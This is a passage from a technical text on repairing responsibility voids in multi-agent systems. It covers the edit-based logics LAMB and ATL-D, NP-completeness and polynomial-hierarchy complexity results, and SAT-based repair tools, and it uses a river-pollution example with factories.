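With two factories, the stock limit is the smallest repair if we count transitions and the largest if we count actions. With ten factories, the treatment plant is by far the smallest repair counted in actions, although it may well cost the most money. We could also count sensors, but that count depends on the design too, since one flow meter can replace ten separate sensors.

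Galimullin and colleagues measure an update in ATL-D, the logic of granting and revoking actions, by the number of symbols needed to write it. This favours blunt changes. "A may never dump" is shorter than "A may not dump when the river already carries a load", although the second rule restricts A less.

None of these units measures what a change costs, and Galimullin and colleagues leave assigning costs to different kinds of change to future work. A designer who already has those costs can add them up for each candidate repair without making the search harder in principle.

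### Three elementary edits

The Logic for ATL Model Building, or LAMB, describes changes in very small steps. Galimullin and colleagues give every state a name and allow three elementary edits:

- *Relabel*: make a label true or false in a named state.
- *Redirect*: make one action profile lead from one named state to another.
- *Add*: create a state with a new name. At first it has no true labels, and every action profile leads back to it.

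The fine for failing to match took 13 of these edits. A ban that nobody can break takes one redirection for each forbidden profile, which sends the agents back to the state where they chose it.

Edits go in brackets before a formula about the edited model, as in ATL-D. Let *start* be the river's start state and *clean* the end state after (0,0). Then [*start* –(1,0)→ *clean*] *check* means that the river passes the void check once the model is edited so that (1,0) leads from *start* to *clean*.

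LAMB has no edit for revoking an action, because every agent has every action in every state, but the designer can make an action useless. Disabling A's outlet this way takes two redirections, one sending (1,0) where (0,0) leads and the other sending (1,1) where (0,1) leads, although the first alone closes the void.

Testing a proposed list of edits takes polynomial time. The program makes the first edit, evaluates the rest of the formula in the new model, and repeats this until no edits remain. Each edit changes one label or one transition, or adds one state, so the models stay small, and the program can check each one with the ordinary ATL procedure. But the time is polynomial in the size of the model, which grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten factories with two actions each give 1,024 transitions from the start state.

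An extended version of LAMB can express that a formula is true whichever of several updates takes place. A designer could use it when they don't know which of two laws a parliament will pass. Evaluating formulas then becomes PSPACE-complete. It still needs only polynomial memory, but it may take exponential time because a short formula can stand for a very large number of combinations.

### One edit on the river

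With 20 kg at each factory, the four action profiles lead to four end states. The void check depends only on whether the fish are alive in the end state, so each profile has only one relevant change. A harmful profile can become harmless, and the one harmless profile can become harmful.

| Edit | Harmless profiles afterwards | Who can guarantee that the fish live | Void closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
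| (1,0) becomes harmless | (0,0), (1,0) | B, by holding back | yes |
| (0,1) becomes harmless | (0,0), (0,1) | A, by holding back | yes |
| (1,1) becomes harmless | (0,0), (1,1) | nobody | no |
| (0,0) becomes harmful | none | nobody | no |

Each of the first three edits leaves two harmful profiles, but only two of the edits work. B can hold back safely whatever A does if (0,0) and (1,0) are both harmless, and A can hold back safely whatever B does if (0,0) and (0,1) are. Neither factory takes the same action in (0,0) and (1,1), so making (1,1) harmless gives neither a safe action.

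This could happen in practice if A's waste were acid and B's alkaline, so that either load alone killed the fish but the two together neutralised each other. To keep the fish alive, each factory would have to match a choice it could not see. If B decided second and saw what A had done, B could always match it, removing the responsibility void.

The two edits that work have the same effects on the fish as repairs from earlier sections. Making (0,1) harmless corresponds to cutting B's stock to 10 kg, and making (1,0) harmless corresponds to cutting A's.

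The number of edits changes if the system must also let some waste leave. Redirecting (0,1) to *clean* closes the void, but both factories still have their waste in that state. The designer needs an end state where B's waste is gone and the fish are alive. The designer can add a state, label it "waste gone" and redirect (0,1) to it, which takes three edits, or remove the label *bad* from the end state that (0,1) already leads to, which takes one.

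The shorter repair is also the more dangerous one to allow, because saving the fish and no longer counting dead fish as harm are the same edit in the model. If all three fatal profiles led to a single state called "dead fish", relabelling that state would remove every void on the river without saving any fish. A designer should therefore decide before the search which labels and transitions a repair may change, and allow only edits that correspond to something the authority can do.

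### How hard the bounded repair problem is

The *bounded repair problem* is to decide whether a repair of at most a given size exists. Galimullin and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete for LAMB when the goal can be any formula of the logic. They proved the same for ATL-D, whether the designer may grant actions, revoke them or do both.

Each result combines an upper bound with a lower bound. The upper bound is membership in NP, which means that a program that guessed the right edits could confirm them in polynomial time. Bounded repair for voids is in NP if the model lists every state and transition, because the void check is an ATL formula whose length grows only linearly with the number of agents.

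The lower bound means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Both proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r".

For LAMB, the proof uses a model with one agent and one state, in which every label is false. The goal is the list of clauses, and a repair makes some of the labels true. Such a repair exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. The difficulty comes entirely from the goal, because the agent's choices make no difference.

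The proof for ATL-D also uses one agent, but this one moves from a clause to one of its terms, then to the variable in that term, and then to "true" or "false". At first the agent has no action for the last step. Two actions can be granted at each variable, one leading to "true" and the other to "false". The goal requires that from every clause the agent can reach a variable that leads to the value the clause needs and *cannot* lead to the other value. For the clauses "p₁ or p₂ or p₃" and "not p₁ or not p₃ or p₄", granting the "true" action at p₂ and p₄ is enough. A variant of the proof starts with all the actions present and revokes some of them.

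Neither proof shows that voids are hard to repair, because the void check always has the same form and uses only one label, so it cannot express the goals used in those proofs. With a single agent, void repair is easy. A void then exists only if the agent cannot avoid the harm. If granting one action in one state counts as one change, a shortest-path search finds the fewest grants that open a harmless path.

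With two agents, void repair is hard for the same unit. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Suppose a driver takes a fatal load of waste towards the river along one of several roads. An inspector sees which road the driver has taken and stops the lorry at one site along it. If the site has a treatment plant, the inspector can treat the load or let it through. Otherwise, the load goes into the river and the fish die.

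The inspector can guarantee that the fish live if and only if every road passes a site with a plant. If the driver takes a road without one, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. The inspector could not have prevented the deaths on that road, and the driver could not have guaranteed survival by taking another, because the inspector might have let the load through. Closing the void with the fewest plants therefore means choosing the smallest set of sites that includes at least one on every road. If three roads pass sites 1 and 2, sites 2 and 3, and sites 3 and 4 respectively, plants at sites 2 and 3 are enough, but a single plant is not.

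Computer scientists call this the hitting set problem, and it is NP-complete. Void repair is therefore also NP-complete if the designer measures a repair's size by counting plants. The argument does not apply if the designer instead counts the symbols in an ATL-D update, because "the inspector can treat waste everywhere" is shorter than any list of particular sites.

Some repairs avoid this difficulty. Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm for redistributing control takes polynomial time, but it does not try to minimize the change to the existing distribution.

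### Systems with a compact description

A table of outcomes for 50 factories with two actions each has about 10¹⁵ rows, but the rule that the fish live only if nobody dumps fits on one line. Jiang and Naumov studied the void check for systems described compactly by a logical formula that specifies which action profiles are acceptable. In these systems, every agent acts once, in a fixed order, and sees all earlier choices. Shi had already shown that the check takes polynomial time when the decision tree is given explicitly. That method gives only an exponential bound for a compact description, because the tree can be exponentially larger than the formula.

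The exact complexity falls within the polynomial hierarchy. A problem in Πₖ amounts to deciding whether a statement with k alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", starting with "for all", is true. For Σₖ, the statement starts with "there is" instead, and Σ₁ is NP.

A system has no voids if, *for all* action profiles that cause harm, *there is* an action some agent could have taken such that, *for all* choices by later agents, no harm occurs. These three alternating quantifiers put the problem of checking that a system has no voids in Π₃.

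The test for diffusion is simpler. It requires that, for all harmful profiles, at most one agent had an action that would have prevented harm however later agents responded. An agent had no such action if, for all its actions, some response by later agents leads to harm. This "for all" merges with the one over harmful profiles, leaving two blocks of quantifiers, so the test is in Π₂.

Jiang and Naumov proved that the void check is Π₃-complete and the diffusion check is Π₂-complete, so these bounds are exact. For voids, they turn any statement "for all x there is a y such that for all z, φ" into a system with three agents. The first agent chooses x, the second chooses y and sets a switch, and the third chooses z. The outcome is acceptable only if φ is true and the switch is on.

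If the statement is true, the second agent can always guarantee an acceptable outcome, so it is responsible for every bad one. If the statement is false, the first agent can choose an x for which no y is safe. If it does so and the second agent leaves the switch off, the outcome is bad. The second agent could not have guaranteed a good outcome, and the other two do not control the switch, so nobody is responsible. Three agents are therefore enough to make the check hard, as long as each has very many possible actions.

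Checking for voids and diffusion together is only Π₂-complete, although one would expect a combined check to be at least as hard as each of its parts. Once the only responsible agent has chosen, as Ann does in the dance team, every continuation of that choice ends the same way. The check can therefore confirm that the agent could have prevented the harm by finding one harmless continuation instead of examining them all, which removes the last "for all".

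Higher-order responsibility makes the check harder. Each further order adds two more blocks, because it adds the condition that somebody had an action that would have ruled out the remaining void whatever the later agents did. Jiang and Naumov proved that checking whether somebody is always responsible at order d or lower is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which puts it at level 2d + 1, or level 5 for order 2 and level 7 for order 3.

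For any particular system, the difficulty eventually stops rising. For n agents, n orders are enough whenever the harm is avoidable, so from order n onwards the check only has to find one acceptable profile, which is a problem in NP.

These papers do not discuss the complexity of repair, but an upper bound follows from their results. A program can guess a short repair and then run the check on the repaired system. Guessing adds a "there is" quantifier to the front of the check, so deciding whether a void has a short repair is in Σ₄. This assumes that the repaired system still has a compact description and a fixed order of decisions. The table gives the bound for each check.

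| Requirement for every harmful outcome | Checking it (proved) | Finding a short repair (inferred upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| at least one responsible agent | complete for Π₃ | Σ₄ |
| at most one responsible agent | complete for Π₂ | Σ₃ |
| exactly one responsible agent | complete for Π₂ | Σ₃ |
| somebody responsible at order d or lower | complete for Π, level 2d + 1 | Σ, level 2d + 2 |

The repair bounds may not be tight. The bound on search time is smaller when the designer requires exactly one responsible agent than when several are acceptable, but a repair that leaves exactly one may not exist.

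The same reasoning works for explicit models in which agents do not see everything. We can guess an update and then evaluate an ATEL-D formula on the updated model. Evaluating the formula is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, so the repair problem is in Σ₂ᵖ.

### Searching for a repair in practice

The simplest method is to try all single edits, then all pairs, then all sets of three, and so on, stopping at the first set that works. The repair it finds is certain to be one of the smallest. If there are 1,000 possible edits, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. At 1,000 checks a second, checking all the sets of three takes about two days, and checking all the sets of five would take about 260 years.

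A failed check produces a path to a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible. A program can use this path to narrow the search by skipping every set of edits that leaves the path unchanged and gives no agent the power to prevent the harm along it.

Another approach is to translate the whole problem into one large logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that satisfy the formula. *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) does this for controllers that react to outside signals and whose goals are written in linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which describes what happens along a path. The solver chooses all the transitions and labels of a new controller, while a counter tracks how many differences there are from the old one. A binary search then finds the smallest number of differences for which a solution exists.

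Their edits are relabelling and redirecting, as in LAMB, but they keep a few unreachable states in reserve instead of adding new ones. In their main example, an arbiter gives two clients turns with a shared resource, whether or not they have asked for it. Under a new requirement, a client gets a turn only if it has asked for one. The smallest repair has five edits, one relabelling and four redirections. One redirection covers two different input signals, so by LAMB's count it would be two edits, making six in total.

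The program also explains each repair by showing a run of the old controller that breaks the requirement and naming the edits that rule this run out. It repeats this until it has explained every edit. A river authority could explain a new rule to the factories in the same way, starting with a run in which the fish die and nobody is responsible.

Baumeister and colleagues compared their program with BoSy, a tool that builds a new controller from scratch. Their times include the explanations.

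| Task | Edits | Repair | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| arbiter, from 2 to 4 clients | 3 | 1.4 s | 0.3 s |
| arbiter, from 4 to 6 clients | 3 | 139 s | 34 s |
| arbiter, from 4 to 8 clients | – | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| arbiter that grants only on request, from 2 to 3 clients | 19 | 288 s | 26 s |
| part of a bus controller, from 4 to 6 clients | 22 | 973 s | 6 s |

Repair was slower in every test that finished, even when three edits were enough. The controllers in those tests had at most 12 states. In theory, small repairs should be quick to find, because the time grows only polynomially with the size of the controller if the number of edits is fixed, but this encoding does not take advantage of that. The benefit of repair is that it keeps most of the old controller.

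The program cannot repair voids, because LTL cannot express what an agent could have done. *MsATL* (Niewiadomski, Kacprzak and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that searches for models of ATL formulas. A SAT solver proposes part of a model, and a second component checks whether any completion of it might satisfy the formula. If none can, the solver rules out all those completions at once. On random formulas about agents with incomplete information, the tool took between 12 seconds and 58 minutes, depending on the formula and the number of local states per agent (two to five).

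Niewiadomski and colleagues mention repair as a use for such methods, but their tool builds models from scratch. If the void check were its only requirement, the tool could return a model in which nothing happens. Adding the edit counter from the work on controllers would keep the search close to the original system. The two techniques together look like a plausible basis for a void-repair tool.

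Faster checking would help too, since guess-and-check methods run the check once for every candidate. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, presents methods for testing what agents with incomplete information can guarantee, and reports results on models with millions of states. The methods compute lower and upper bounds on the answer instead of calculating it exactly. If the lower bound shows that an agent has an ability, the agent certainly has it. This is enough to confirm that a repaired system passes, because the void check tests only for abilities. If the bounds differ, the candidate repair may still be good, but the designer needs another method to find out.

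Galimullin and colleagues propose extending existing model checkers so that, when a model fails the check, the program would construct an edit that fixes it. They leave the algorithms to future work, and nobody has yet published running times for repairing voids. On small models, a designer can test combinations of edits without such a tool. If the authority lists 20 edits it could make, there are only 1,350 ways to choose one to three of them, and each takes one run of the check.
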